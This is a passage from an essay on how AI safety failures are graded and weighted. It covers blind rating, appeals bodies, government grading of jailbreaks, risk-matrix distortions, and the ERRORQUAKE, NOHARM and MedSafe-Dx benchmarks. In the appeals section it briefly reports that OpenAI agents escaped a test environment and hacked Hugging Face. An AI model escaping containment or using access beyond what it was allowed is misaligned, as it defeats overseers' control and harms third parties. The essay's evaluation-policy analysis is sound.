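Weights fixed in advance can also turn out to be bad. An evaluator who discovers this should publish results under both the original and corrected weights, and use the corrected ones next time. Quietly replacing the weights would again let the evaluator choose them to suit the results.

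### Blind rating and published reasons

If raters don't know which company's model produced a failure, they can't favor that company on purpose. This is easy to arrange in a benchmark, and Bassett and colleagues did it in their hospital study. Hiding the company is less reliable when raters recognize a model's style, and impossible when the incident has been in the news.

Even so, blind rating could have helped in the Fable dispute, where the main factual disagreement was whether Fable gave attackers anything they couldn't get from other models. Security experts could have ranked unlabeled exploit code from Fable and the eight other models by how much each sample would help an attacker. If Anthropic was right, Fable's code shouldn't have stood out. This would have taken a few days at most, and the result would have been more convincing than Anthropic's own comparison.

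Publishing the reasons for a rating takes even less effort. If a grader publishes the score on each axis, a short explanation and the baseline, outsiders can see which judgment the level depends on. For example, Anthropic named the models it had tested, so anyone with the Amazon report can try to repeat the comparison.

But few people have that report, and publishing the details of a working jailbreak could help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some information has to stay secret until there is a fix, but they object to secrecy agreements that never expire. Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounty programs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks both have secrecy rules. Anthropic's rules apply even to jailbreaks it has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure. Outsiders can't check grades in those programs, even after the danger has passed.

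### A second body that can change the grade

Blind rating makes manipulation harder and published reasons make it easier to spot, but someone still needs the power to correct a bad grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want independent experts to hear appeals against developers' grades. A developer could overrule an expert only if its leadership signed off, and published statistics would include the number of times this happened.

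One longer-term proposal is a clearinghouse that would grade reports itself and alert every affected company. Longpre and Appel (2025) had already called for a similar center in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The model for such a center is CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. No vendor can use CERT/CC to keep a finding secret indefinitely. Since July 2026, a tool called FLARE-AI has sent reports of AI flaws into the CERT/CC process, though AI companies can choose whether to engage with it.

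Who is allowed to appeal can affect the total severity score. Suppose a grader rates 100 failures that are all moderate, but mistakenly calls ten severe and ten mild. With weights of 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe, the correct total is 800. The table shows what happens if every appeal succeeds.

| Who can appeal | Grades corrected | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 890 |
| Only the developer | The ten severe ones | 730 |
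| Only the reporters | The ten mild ones | 960 |
| Both | All twenty | 800 |

Every correction here is justified, but allowing appeals from only one side still shifts the total in that side's favor. The floor in the CJS draft has the same effect as allowing appeals only from reporters, because a grader can raise levels that are too low but can't lower ones that are too high. This may be a sensible counterweight while developers do the initial scoring, but if a cautious regulator did it, the floor would tend to inflate the levels.

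The second body should also write down its own grade before it sees the developer's. Otherwise it will probably defer to a "low" rating from the developer in some cases, as Riley and colleagues' translation reviewers did with planted errors.

The EU's AI Office has started to act as a second body. OpenAI told the office that agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But Fischer and Presta say it is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report the hack at all. If it didn't, the office could examine the incident partly because OpenAI chose to report it. A body that relies on companies to report incidents can correct low grades, but it will miss the incidents they don't report.

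### Should governments do the grading?

A government agency could require companies to hand over their records. It has no AI product to protect, can test several companies' models in the same way, and may have intelligence on what attackers are trying to do.

CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on other developers' models, and grade them. The agencies would consider how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the resulting content is, how many people could use the technique, and whether it works only in a single exchange or also in long tasks carried out by agents. The CJS draft covers most of this but has no separate axis for long tasks. CNAS doesn't say how to combine the four judgments into a grade, so two agencies could agree on all four and still assign different grades.

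*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have government agencies set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards required at each level, much as they do for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. The levels would cover whole models rather than individual failures, but the reasoning also applies to failures, because companies that rate the danger of their own products have a financial interest in the result.

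The Fable case is also a good argument against government grading. The government acted without an agreed scale three days after the model's release, and reversed itself 18 days later. If Anthropic's tests were right, users around the world lost access because of something a much weaker model could do.

Officials also have an incentive to rate failures too severely. If they underrate a jailbreak and an attack follows, they will get the blame, while an unnecessary shutdown mostly hurts the company and its users. But governments also buy AI, which could make some officials reluctant to give a supplier a bad rating. According to the same policy proposal, the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work.

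Governments can also keep using a poor scale for a long time. Resilient Cyber points out that for years US agencies based deadlines for fixing software flaws on CVSS scores, even though the scores don't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw. A federal directive has since replaced that approach.

CNAS argues instead that the government acted as it did in the Fable case because it had no standing process, and that a reliable assessment would have led to a more measured response. This is plausible, but it depends on keeping the graders separate from the officials who decide what to do. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which ordered the export controls. If CAISI had then graded the jailbreak as minor, it would have contradicted its own superiors.

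Security agencies are also suited to rating only some kinds of failure. They are well placed to judge whether a jailbreak would help someone attack a power grid, but they have no special insight into how patients would compare a wrong dose with a leaked diagnosis.

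## How coarse rating scales distort a total

A coarse rating scale can distort a total even when nobody has a stake in the result. Harm ranges from a wasted minute to thousands of deaths, but a scale such as mild, moderate and severe has only three levels to cover that range. How the total is distorted depends on the weights given to those levels, and weights that correct one distortion tend to make another worse.

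### Very unequal harms in one level

*The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2014) examines a scale for drilling accidents whose top level starts at a loss of $20 million. BP's Macondo blowout cost about $50 billion, more than 2,000 times as much as a $21 million accident, but both fall in the top level.

The top level of a scale is especially prone to this because it has no upper limit. On a three-level scale, "severe" could cover both a wrong dose that kills one patient and working instructions for an attack that kills thousands. Model B's four severe failures add 96 points to its total whichever kind they are.

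If severe failures do 24 times as much harm as mild ones on average, a weight of 24 overestimates some and underestimates others. In a large test, these errors roughly cancel, but only if the model's severe failures are typical. Suppose two models have four severe failures each. One model's are each as bad as 16 mild failures, and the other's are each as bad as 60. Both models get 96 points, but the correct totals are 64 and 240. A larger test wouldn't help, because the models would keep making different kinds of severe failure.

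### Equal steps when harm multiplies

Numbering the levels 1, 2 and 3 and adding up the numbers assumes that harm grows by the same amount at each step. If each level is really ten times as bad as the one below, the totals for Models A and B come out badly wrong:

| Weights | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 2 : 3 (equal steps) | 80 | 44 |
| 1 : 10 : 100 (tenfold steps) | 160 | 480 |

On a rating scale with equal steps, B seems to do about half as much harm as A, but it actually does three times as much. This is because the scale counts each severe failure as 3 mild ones, when it should count as 100.

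Thomas and colleagues measure this distortion with a "lie factor", the percentage increase in harm from one level to another divided by the percentage increase in the score. Between the third and fourth levels of the drilling scale, the midpoint loss rises from $625,000 to $3 million, or 380%. The score rises from 3 to 4, or 33%, so the lie factor is 11.4. Across nine published scales, the average lie factor for losses ranged from 1 to 745.

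A high lie factor can be harmless. Earthquake magnitudes also rise slowly while the energy released rises enormously, but this doesn't mislead anyone who knows the scale is logarithmic. Adding the magnitudes together is a mistake, and so is adding Anthropic's jailbreak levels, which are exponential too.

### Wrong grades under steep weights

Steep weights account for harm that multiplies from one severity level to the next, but they also increase the effect of grading mistakes on the total. Suppose a grader calls two of Model A's 60 mild failures severe. With weights of 1:8:24, A's total rises from 140 to 58 + 80 + 48 = 186, which is above B's 164, so errors in 3% of the mild grades reverse the ranking. With weights of 1:2:3, the same two mistakes would raise A's total only from 80 to 84.

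The same error rate also affects the two models differently. If a grader calls 2% of mild failures severe and 2% of severe failures mild, A's expected total rises by about 28 points, because A has 60 mild failures that the grader could misgrade, while B's rises by about 7. Grading errors therefore raise the total more for a model with many mild failures than for one with few, even if the grader has no bias toward either.

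Even errors that are equally likely in both directions can distort the total. Suppose mild, moderate and severe failures have weights of 1, 8 and 24, and a grader who is unsure about a moderate failure calls it mild half the time and severe half the time. Its average weight is then (1 + 24) ÷ 2 = 12.5 instead of 8, because calling it severe adds 16 points and calling it mild removes only 7. The errors would cancel only if the moderate weight were halfway between the other two, as it is with weights of 1:2:3. A more careful grader, who errs one level up 10% of the time and one level down 10% of the time, would still give moderate failures an average weight of 8.9, which is 11% too high.

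Asking more raters won't fix this if the evaluator averages their weights, because the average approaches 12.5 rather than 8. Taking the median grade and then applying the weight fixes it if the failure really is moderate. But raters may also split because the outcome is uncertain. If advice is equally likely to do almost nothing or to kill someone, 12.5 is a fair weight and "moderate" is too low. The grades are the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to ask raters why they chose them.

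Raters can also avoid the ends of a scale. Thomas and colleagues found that, in six oil industry studies, 83% of the scores for probability fell in the middle of the scale, but only 52% of those for consequences did. Evenly spread scores on a five-level scale would put 60% in the middle three levels, so the consequence scores are weak evidence that people avoid extreme grades for harm. If they did, each severe failure they rated moderate would lower a model's total by 16 points.

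### What risk matrices can and cannot rank

Risk analysts have studied these problems mainly in risk matrices, which are tables with frequency levels on one axis and severity levels on the other. Each cell has a color, usually green for low risk, yellow for medium and red for high. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The two hazards in the other pairs often share a color, or the matrix may rank them in the wrong order.

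Cox starts by requiring only that every hazard in a red cell be a greater risk than every hazard in a green one, where risk means frequency times severity. Hazards of equal risk lie on a curve that slopes downward, since a more severe hazard must be rarer to carry the same risk. Cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so these curves cross them. If a red cell and a green cell shared an edge, some hazards on the green side would therefore be riskier than some on the red side. Since red and green cells can't share an edge, a matrix needs at least three colors.

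Two more requirements are that a small rise in both frequency and severity shouldn't move a hazard straight from green to red, and that equal risks should get the same color as far as a grid allows. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that only one coloring of a three-by-three matrix then works. The lowest row and the leftmost column are green, the top right corner is red, and everything else is yellow. This is awkward for safety because the lowest row includes hazards with the lowest frequency and the highest severity, so the matrix has to color the rarest disasters green.

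Matrices do worst when severe hazards are rare and mild ones common, which is the usual pattern for AI failures. Suppose a matrix splits severity and frequency into low and high at 0.5, and each hazard's frequency is 0.75 minus its severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.6 has a frequency of 0.15 and a risk of 0.09. One with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35 and a risk of 0.14. The matrix rates the first "medium", because its severity is high, and the second "low". Every "medium" hazard on this line is less risky than every "low" one, so picking the riskier of the two at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

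It is less clear how often this happens with real hazards. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) built a matrix for twelve infections transmitted by blood transfusion. Frequency and severity had a rank correlation of −0.81, so a misleading result was possible. The green cells contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, from 0.003 to 3, but the matrix didn't put any of the twelve infections in the wrong order. To produce the reversal that Cox described, the researchers had to invent extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. They advise continuing to use matrices to start a discussion, but not relying on the colors to make the decision.

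A weighted total avoids part of the problem because it uses the actual number of failures instead of a frequency level. It still relies on severity levels, which may be too coarse to rank two models. Suppose "mild" covers harms from 0.3 to 3, "moderate" from 3 to 15 and "severe" from 15 to 60. Model A's true total could be from 48 to 330, and Model B's from 84 to 390. The extremes are unlikely because they require every failure to fall at the same end of its level, but the two ranges overlap widely.

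An ISO standard quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues warns that "risks cannot be aggregated" in a matrix, meaning that no number of low risks equals a medium one. A weighted total treats some number of minor failures as equal to a more serious one, so its weights need support from outside the grades.

### How cut-offs change a ranking

Companies often number the levels of probability and loss in a risk matrix and multiply the two numbers to get a score, with higher scores for greater risks. Thomas and colleagues give an example with three things that can go wrong while drilling a well. The table compares each one's score with its expected loss, which is its probability times the midpoint of its loss range.

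| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $3 million | $1.2 million | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $12.5 million | $1.25 million | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | 2 × 6 = 12 |

The blowout has the highest expected loss but the lowest score. Some companies number the levels the other way, with 1 as the worst, and deal with the lowest score first. The scores then become 6, 8 and 5, and the blowout moves from last place to first. Of the 30 oil industry papers in the survey, 5 numbered their levels this way and the other 25 gave the worst level the highest number. All 30 broke at least one of Cox's rules.

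The boundaries between levels can matter just as much. Thomas and colleagues made each loss boundary a fixed multiple of the one below and varied the multiple. With 1 as the worst level, the blowout ranked last at a multiple of 3.0 and first at 3.4. The start of the top level had moved from $8.1 million to about $13.4 million, which dropped the other two outcomes a level but not the blowout. With the more common numbering, moving the loss boundaries never changed the order, but the order was still wrong because the blowout was always last. Moving the probability boundaries in the same way did change the order, and the blowout went from tied for first at a multiple of 2.2 to last at 2.25.

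A weighted total doesn't multiply two level numbers, so reversing the numbering can't distort it in this way, but moving a boundary between levels can. Suppose "moderate" means a delay in treatment of more than 48 hours, and the evaluator changes this to 24 hours. If four of Model A's mild failures become moderate and none of B's do, A's total rises from 140 to 168, and B looks safer. Neither definition is obviously wrong, so the evaluator should fix the boundaries, like the weights, before seeing the results.

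### ERRORQUAKE: nine levels and 21 models

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) is the largest attempt to measure severity on a finer scale. It tests 21 open-weight models on 10,000 factual questions about subjects such as law, biology and finance. Its scale has nine levels, from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A correct answer gets 0, a wrong year for a major event gets 2, and an invented law or court case gets 4. Two model judges score each answer, and a third judges the answer if their scores differ by more than one point.

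Three people also rated 519 answers from 15 of the models. The ICC for a single rating was 0.66 for people and 0.37 for judges. Averaging raised these to 0.85 for three people and 0.55 for two judges, so two judges' average was still less reliable than one person's rating. Some of the gap may arise because Wang chose the answers that people rated to cover five bands of severity, and a wider spread of severity raises the ICC.

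The judges were also too harsh. An expert who audited 340 of their 2.0 grades would have given 114 of those answers (33.5%) a 0 or a 0.5. Among people's 2.0 grades, 13.7% were overcalls like these. The judges often penalized correct answers for hedging, rounding a number, or calling a ruler a king instead of an emperor, so in some cases they saw a failure where there was none, rather than just choosing the wrong level.

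At the top of the scale, a pilot with 100 answers suggests that judges flag about five times as many severe errors as a person would. Wang reports that the judges caught every answer a person considered severe. But the published rates imply that a person rated only two answers at level 2.5 or above, which is too few to reliably estimate how many severe errors judges miss.

Wang sums up each model's errors with a slope, *b*, borrowed from the study of earthquakes:

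**log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m**

N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, and a depends on the total number of errors. If b is 1, errors become ten times rarer with each extra point of severity. A smaller b means severe errors make up a larger share of the errors included in the fit.

The main result is that 85 of the 210 pairs of models have similar error rates but clearly different slopes (the slopes' 95% confidence intervals don't overlap). Wang says this count uses scores that people agreed on. But people rated only 15 models, which make 105 pairs, so a count of 85 would mean that about four in five pairs met both conditions.

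The human sample, with about 35 answers per model, is also far too small for such a result. The lowest slope in the human data is 0.72 and the highest is 1.27. Under Wang's formula for the uncertainty, the range for the lowest reaches up to about 0.98 and the range for the highest reaches down to about 0.81, so even these two overlap. Wang also mentions 186,521 items scored by human consensus, but the appendix cited for them contains only results from model judges. Those results give 31 pairs, and the count varied from 7 to 58 when Wang combined the judges' scores in other ways.

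Wang's clearest example is a comparison of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which both got 58.6% of questions wrong. DeepSeek's slope was 0.66 and Ministral's was 1.12, which suggests that DeepSeek makes more of the severe errors. The counts behind the slopes, from the judges' scores on about 4,000 questions, don't support this:

| Severity at or above | DeepSeek-V3.2, errors per million questions | Ministral-14B, errors per million questions |
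|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 150,125 | 208,218 |
| 2.0 | 69,424 | 99,975 |
| 2.5 | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| 3.0 | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| 3.5 | 501 | 752 |

The models are equal at 3.0 and above, with about 17 errors each in the test. DeepSeek has fewer errors at every other threshold in the table.

The likely explanation is that Wang's method chooses a separate starting point for each model's slope. On the full set of questions, it fitted DeepSeek's slope to errors of 0.5 or more and Ministral's only to errors of 2.5 or more. Because the scale stops at 4, a slope that starts higher covers a narrower range and tends to look steeper. Across the 21 models, the two slopes that start at 0.5 are the shallowest, and all six that start at 3.0 are among the seven steepest.

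The correlation between slope and model size also depends on where the slopes start. With Wang's method, larger models tend to have smaller slopes (a correlation of −0.56 across 14 models), which Wang takes to mean that they make relatively more severe errors. When every slope starts at 1.5, the correlation becomes +0.84, and at 0.5 it is +0.79. Wang's explanation is that larger models make fewer small slips but a larger share of their serious errors are extreme. Even if this is true, larger models aren't necessarily more dangerous. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, two of the smallest, had the most errors at 3.0 and above, roughly 63,000 and 53,000 per million questions, while Llama-4-Maverick and Qwen3-Next-80B had about 3,000.

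Wang then tested coarser scales. Cutting the nine levels to seven reduced the rank correlation with the original order of slopes to 0.43, and cutting them to five reduced it to 0.16. In Wang's pilot study, the human rater could reliably distinguish only six of the nine levels. A ranking that changes this much when the evaluator merges levels that people can barely tell apart probably depends on noise. Wang concludes that evaluators must use all nine levels, but a better conclusion is that they shouldn't rank models by this slope. The test doesn't show that a weighted total would be equally sensitive to merging levels.

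The study better supports its basic point that models with similar error rates can differ in severity. Wang compared simple counts of errors at 3.0 and above, with no slope, and found 58 pairs of models with similar error rates but significantly different numbers of severe errors. This result also depends on the judges, whose rate of overcalls ranged from 15% for some models to 55% for others. Some of the 58 differences could reflect how wordy a model is instead of how severe its errors are.

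### Using more levels

Adding levels to a scale narrows the range of harm that each level covers. If each level covers a tenfold range and its weight is the geometric midpoint of that range, no weight is wrong by more than a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of 10), except in the open-ended top level. If each level covers only a doubling of harm, the largest error falls to a factor of about 1.4, but covering harms from 1 to 1,000 takes ten levels instead of three.

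People and models may not be able to use a scale with many levels. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared human and model ratings on different scales and found the closest agreement on a 0 to 5 scale when they pooled all their tasks. They also warn that pooled figures can hide large differences between benchmarks, so 0 to 5 isn't necessarily best for severity. Agreement is also the wrong thing to maximize on its own, because two raters will agree perfectly on a scale with one level, even though it can't separate minor failures from severe ones.

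In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) lists 24 problems with risk matrices and argues for replacing them with fully quantitative methods. In a safety evaluation, this would mean estimating each failure's harm in deaths, dollars or lost days. Doing so would remove the severity levels and their boundaries, but incident records contain too little data to support most of these estimates, and a figure such as "0.03 deaths" can look much more certain than it is.

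Evaluators can also keep the levels and weight each level's points by its probability, as in the expected-severity method for model judges. This prevents a failure near a boundary from jumping from 8 points to 24 because of a small change in the judge's assessment, but someone has to check the probabilities against expert grades. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) takes a related approach to public hazard warnings, basing them on probabilistic forecasts of severity.

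### Counting only the worst failure

If grades show which failure is worse but not by how much, an evaluator can take the highest grade instead of adding them. Doshi (2026) does this in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* for answers to 200 real patient questions. Three model judges grade each answer from 0 to 5 on each of six kinds of risky language, such as telling the patient to stop a medicine, giving a dose, or making an overconfident medical claim. The answer's overall risk is the highest grade, because severity is "ordinal, not additive". A separate count records how many of the six kinds appear.

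The maximum rule is sensible for a single answer. If a chatbot tells a patient to stop taking insulin, three clumsy remarks about diet don't make the answer much worse, and under this rule they don't change its score.

Even with the rule, Doshi averages the grades across judges and then across the 200 questions, which again treats the steps between levels as equal. One answer at 5 and four at 0 have the same average as five answers at 1, although the first set includes a life-threatening instruction and the second contains only negligible risks.

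The average overall scores for six small models, three general and three adapted for medicine, all fell between 1.24 and 1.43. The models differed more in the separate categories. Two of the medical models mentioned high-risk drugs in instructions or doses less often than their general counterparts but made more severe overconfident claims, and the overall score barely reflected these opposing differences. However, the judges agreed poorly on those two categories. Krippendorff's alpha (another measure of agreement beyond chance) was 0.19 for high-risk drugs and 0.31 for overconfidence, compared with 0.48 for the overall score. The grades also measure risky language whether or not the advice is correct, so they aren't strictly grades of failures.

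Taking the maximum over a whole test works much less well. Model B would be rated "severe" whether it had 4 severe failures or 400, and a single failure wrongly rated severe would make Model A "severe" too. The result also depends on the size of the test, so a developer could get a better grade by testing less. A model that fails severely once in 1,000 runs on average has a 10% chance of showing a severe failure in 100 runs, 63% in 1,000 and almost 100% in 10,000.

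### Reporting the count at every level

The safest way to handle an ordinal scale is to leave out the weights and publish the number of failures at or above each level, as in the comparison of DeepSeek and Ministral. If one model has fewer failures at or above every level, its weighted total will be lower under any weights that rise with severity.

These counts also make the choice between Models A and B easier to understand. A has 70 failures and B has 30, but each has ten that are moderate or worse. Four of B's ten are severe, and none of A's are. A buyer therefore has to decide whether A's 40 extra mild failures are worse than B having four severe failures where A has four moderate ones.

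Reporting the count at each severity level doesn't correct wrong grades or separate unequal harms within a level. Counts at the highest level are small, so each needs a margin of error. With 4 severe failures in 1,000 runs, B's true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 10 in 1,000. A table of counts also gives no overall ranking when each model is better at a different level, so vendors can advertise whichever row suits them.

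## When the choice of weights changes which model looks safer

If one model beat another under every set of weights a reasonable person might pick, nobody would need to settle whether doctors, patients or vendors should choose the weights. An evaluator can check this by rescoring an old test under different weights, without new grading, because evaluators apply the weights after the grading is done. In MQM, for example, evaluators calculate scores only after the translators have finished marking errors, according to *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024).

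### Where Models A and B change places

Fix the mild weight at 1, and call the moderate weight m and the severe weight s. Before dividing by the 1,000 runs, the totals are:

**Model A = 60 + 10m**

**Model B = 20 + 6m + 4s**

Model B scores worse when 20 + 6m + 4s > 60 + 10m, which simplifies to s > m + 10.

| Weights | m + 10 | s | Model A | Model B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 2 : 3 | 12 | 3 | 80 | 44 | B |
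| 1 : 5 : 25 | 15 | 25 | 110 | 150 | A |
| 1 : 8 : 24 | 18 | 24 | 140 | 164 | A |

Only the gap between the severe and moderate weights affects which model looks safer here. Someone who favors weights of 1:8:24 and someone who favors 1:20:100 disagree a lot about severity, but they would choose the same model.

The threshold also depends on the counts, and four severe failures are too few to estimate B's rate precisely. If m is 8 and B has k severe failures, the models tie when s is 72 ÷ k. With three severe failures instead of four, the threshold would rise from 18 to 24, so the models would tie at 140 under 1:8:24. B's true rate of severe failures could plausibly be from about 1 to 10 in 1,000, which puts the threshold anywhere from 72 down to about 7. More test runs might settle this comparison sooner than debating the weights would.

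### The dominance test

The dominance test compares, for each severity level, how many failures two models have at that level or above. If one model has no more than the other for every level, and fewer for at least one, it scores no worse under any weights that rise with severity.

To see why, split the weight of a severe failure into three parts: 1 for being at least mild, m − 1 more for being at least moderate, and s − m more for being severe. A moderate failure gets the first two parts, and a mild one gets only the first. Adding up the parts over all failures gives:

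**total = 1 × (all failures) + (m − 1) × (moderate or worse) + (s − m) × (severe)**

Because the weights rise, no multiplier is negative, so a model with equal or lower counts than another model in all three brackets has an equal or lower total. If each weight is strictly larger than the one below it, a lower count in any bracket, and no higher count in the others, makes the total lower.

Models A and B both fail the test because A has more failures overall (70 against 30) and B has more severe ones (4 against 0). Each has 10 failures that are moderate or worse, so the m − 1 terms cancel when their scores are compared. A's 40 extra failures then add 40 to its score, and B's 4 severe failures add 4(s − m) to its score, so the two models score equally when s − m is 10.

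When two models fail the test, some rising weights favor each of them, though perhaps not weights that anyone would defend.

### Trying a range of weights

When neither model dominates, an evaluator can try many sets of weights and report how often each ranking holds. This method comes from work on composite indicators, such as indexes that rank countries on innovation or inequality. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), calls weights "essentially value judgements" and explains how to test their effect. The analyst gives each disputed choice a range or list of options, picks one at random for each choice, and calculates the ranking. Repeating this many times gives each country a median rank and an interval that contains 90% of its ranks.

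The handbook tests this on an index of technological achievement in 23 countries, using weights from 20 experts and several ways of scaling and combining the data. The top and bottom countries stayed apart, but the ranks of those in the middle changed a lot. The method of combining the indicators affected the ranks most. With equal weights, South Korea ranked 5th when the analysts added the indicators and 16th when they multiplied them. The JRC (2017) later added similar intervals to the country ranks in an index from Oxfam and Development Finance International.

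For Models A and B, suppose the moderate weight is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 10. The result then depends on the range for the severe weight:

| Range for the severe weight | A looks safer | B looks safer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 40% | 60% |
| 10 to 30 | 70% | 30% |
| 10 to 50 | 85% | 15% |

Even with the range fixed at 10 to 50, A's share falls from 85% to 71% if the evaluator treats a weight between 10 and 20 as just as likely as one between 20 and 40. These percentages are therefore not the probability that A is safer. For two models, publishing the threshold is more useful because readers can compare it with their own weights. For a leaderboard of 20 models, rank intervals are more practical, provided the evaluator publishes the range of weights and can defend it.

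### Asking which of two outcomes is worse

Pairwise questions, which ask someone which of two outcomes is worse, can narrow the range and are easier to answer than a request for a weight. The two outcomes need to involve different numbers of failures, such as one fatal overdose against 30 wrong dates, because comparing one overdose with one wrong date only confirms the order of the levels. The severe weight is above 30 if the person judges the overdose worse, and below 30 if they judge the dates worse. Starting from a range of 10 to 50, three questions that each halve the remaining range would narrow it to a span of 5.

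A buyer should choose A over B if they would accept ten extra mild failures to turn one severe failure into a moderate one, and B otherwise.

Questions about importance are less useful than questions about trade-offs. The OECD handbook points out that the weights in a sum are rates of exchange, while a popular method called the analytic hierarchy process has people judge which of two indicators is more important. Someone might call severe failures five times as important as mild ones and still refuse to accept one severe failure to avoid 100 mild ones.

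Some people will say that no number of wrong dates is as bad as a death, and no finite weight can express that view. The handbook recommends methods that don't let one kind of result offset another. The simplest such rule would compare severe failures first and use the others only to break a tie. That rule favors A, but it lets a single severe failure, possibly a fluke, decide a comparison.

A panel's answers can also go in a circle. Suppose three people rank a privacy leak, a wrong dose and a stolen payment from worst to least bad:

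| Person | Worst | Middle | Least bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Leak | Dose | Theft |
| Second | Dose | Theft | Leak |
| Third | Theft | Leak | Dose |

Two of the three think the leak is worse than the dose, two think the dose is worse than the theft, and two think the theft is worse than the leak. No set of weights can match all three majorities. Pairwise answers also don't show what a failure leads to or whose answers should count.

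### NOHARM's rankings under other weights

An earlier version of NOHARM, the benchmark of medical advice, used weights of 1:5:25 instead of the current 1:8:24. To choose the earlier weights, Wu and colleagues listed the five safest models under each combination of weights in a grid and compared each list with those from neighboring combinations. They measured the overlap as the number of models on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists that share four of their five models score 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67.

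The lists changed little around 1:5:25, but other weights in that part of the grid were stable too. The researchers also preferred 1:5:25 because it kept moderate and severe harm well apart, which is a judgment about severity. The change to 1:8:24 also reversed some comparisons. Four moderate failures used to count less than one severe failure (20 against 25), and they now count more (32 against 24).

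Both versions compared each ranking only with its neighbors, so they don't show how different the order of the models would be under weights that rise slowly, such as 1:2:3. The earlier version's results suggest that weighting matters. Among the models tested, o4 mini and GPT-4o mini made the most severe errors, about 40 each over 100 cases, but o1 mini had the lowest weighted safety score. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best weighted score, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was listed first among the models with the fewest severe errors, though the differences in severe errors among the leaders were within the margin of error.

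The clearest reversal came from changing how severe errors were counted. Recommending nothing led to 29 severe errors, fewer than o4 mini's total, so by that count it was safer than o4 mini. But those errors were spread over about 29 cases, while even the worst model had severe errors in only about 22. Recommending nothing was therefore worse than every model when measured by the share of cases with at least one severe error. The weighted safety score in that version partly follows the second method, because it caps the penalty for any one case at that of a single severe error.

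### What moved when MedSafe-Dx changed its rules

MedSafe-Dx tests whether a model can tell from short summaries of synthetic patients which ones need urgent attention. It was developed by Cortico Health Technologies, which builds clinical software. *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick ranked first and second on an earlier leaderboard but rank 9th and 19th out of 20 under the rules released on October 1. The labels and the set of models changed along with the scoring, so the new scoring may not explain the whole drop.

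The original labels gave every patient with the same condition the same severity. Anemia counted as benign even in a patient on a blood thinner with black stools, a sign of internal bleeding. A case needed escalation if any of its three leading diagnoses was severe. In Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx publication tables (v0)*, 156 of 250 cases met this rule, 76 of them only because of the second or third diagnosis. When the company audited 150 cases against a reference based on medical literature, the original labels were wrong in 37 of the 142 cases with a clear answer. GPT-5.6 Terra had been penalized nine times for missing a serious patient, but only one of those penalties was correct according to the reference.

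All eight models now ranked above GPT-5.2 appear to be newer, so its fall may have nothing to do with the change in rules. Llama 4 Maverick's fall is harder to explain that way, because two of the models now above it, gpt-oss-120b and Claude Haiku 4.5, were already included under the old rules in Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Case Breakdown Analysis*. However, Haiku's lead over Maverick is within the margin of error.

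The new rules assign 7 penalty points for missing a serious patient. They assign 1 point for flagging a serious patient for the wrong danger or for escalating a patient who needs only routine care. Cortico Health Technologies calls the 7:1 ratio provisional. The ratio comes from research on the error rates considered tolerable in triage, where about 5% of serious cases may be missed and about 35% of the others escalated unnecessarily, so it doesn't measure relative harm.

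The company didn't calculate results for other ratios, but its published error rates make this possible. Serious and benign cases count equally, so the ranking depends on:

**cost = w × misses + wrong dangers + needless escalations**

Here w is the cost of a miss. Misses and wrong dangers are percentages of serious cases, and needless escalations are a percentage of benign ones. This gives the following ranks among the 20 models:

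| Model | w = 1 | w = 5 | w = 7 | w = 10 | w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18 | 11 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |

GPT-5.2 misses only 2.0% of serious patients but needlessly escalates 40.4% of benign ones, so its rank depends heavily on how much a miss is weighted. GLM-5.3 has the opposite pattern. Maverick stays near the bottom however much a miss is weighted, so the 7:1 ratio can't explain its low rank. Small changes in rank, such as GPT-5.2's move from 9th to 8th, may be due to chance, as the swaps in the essay audit could have been.

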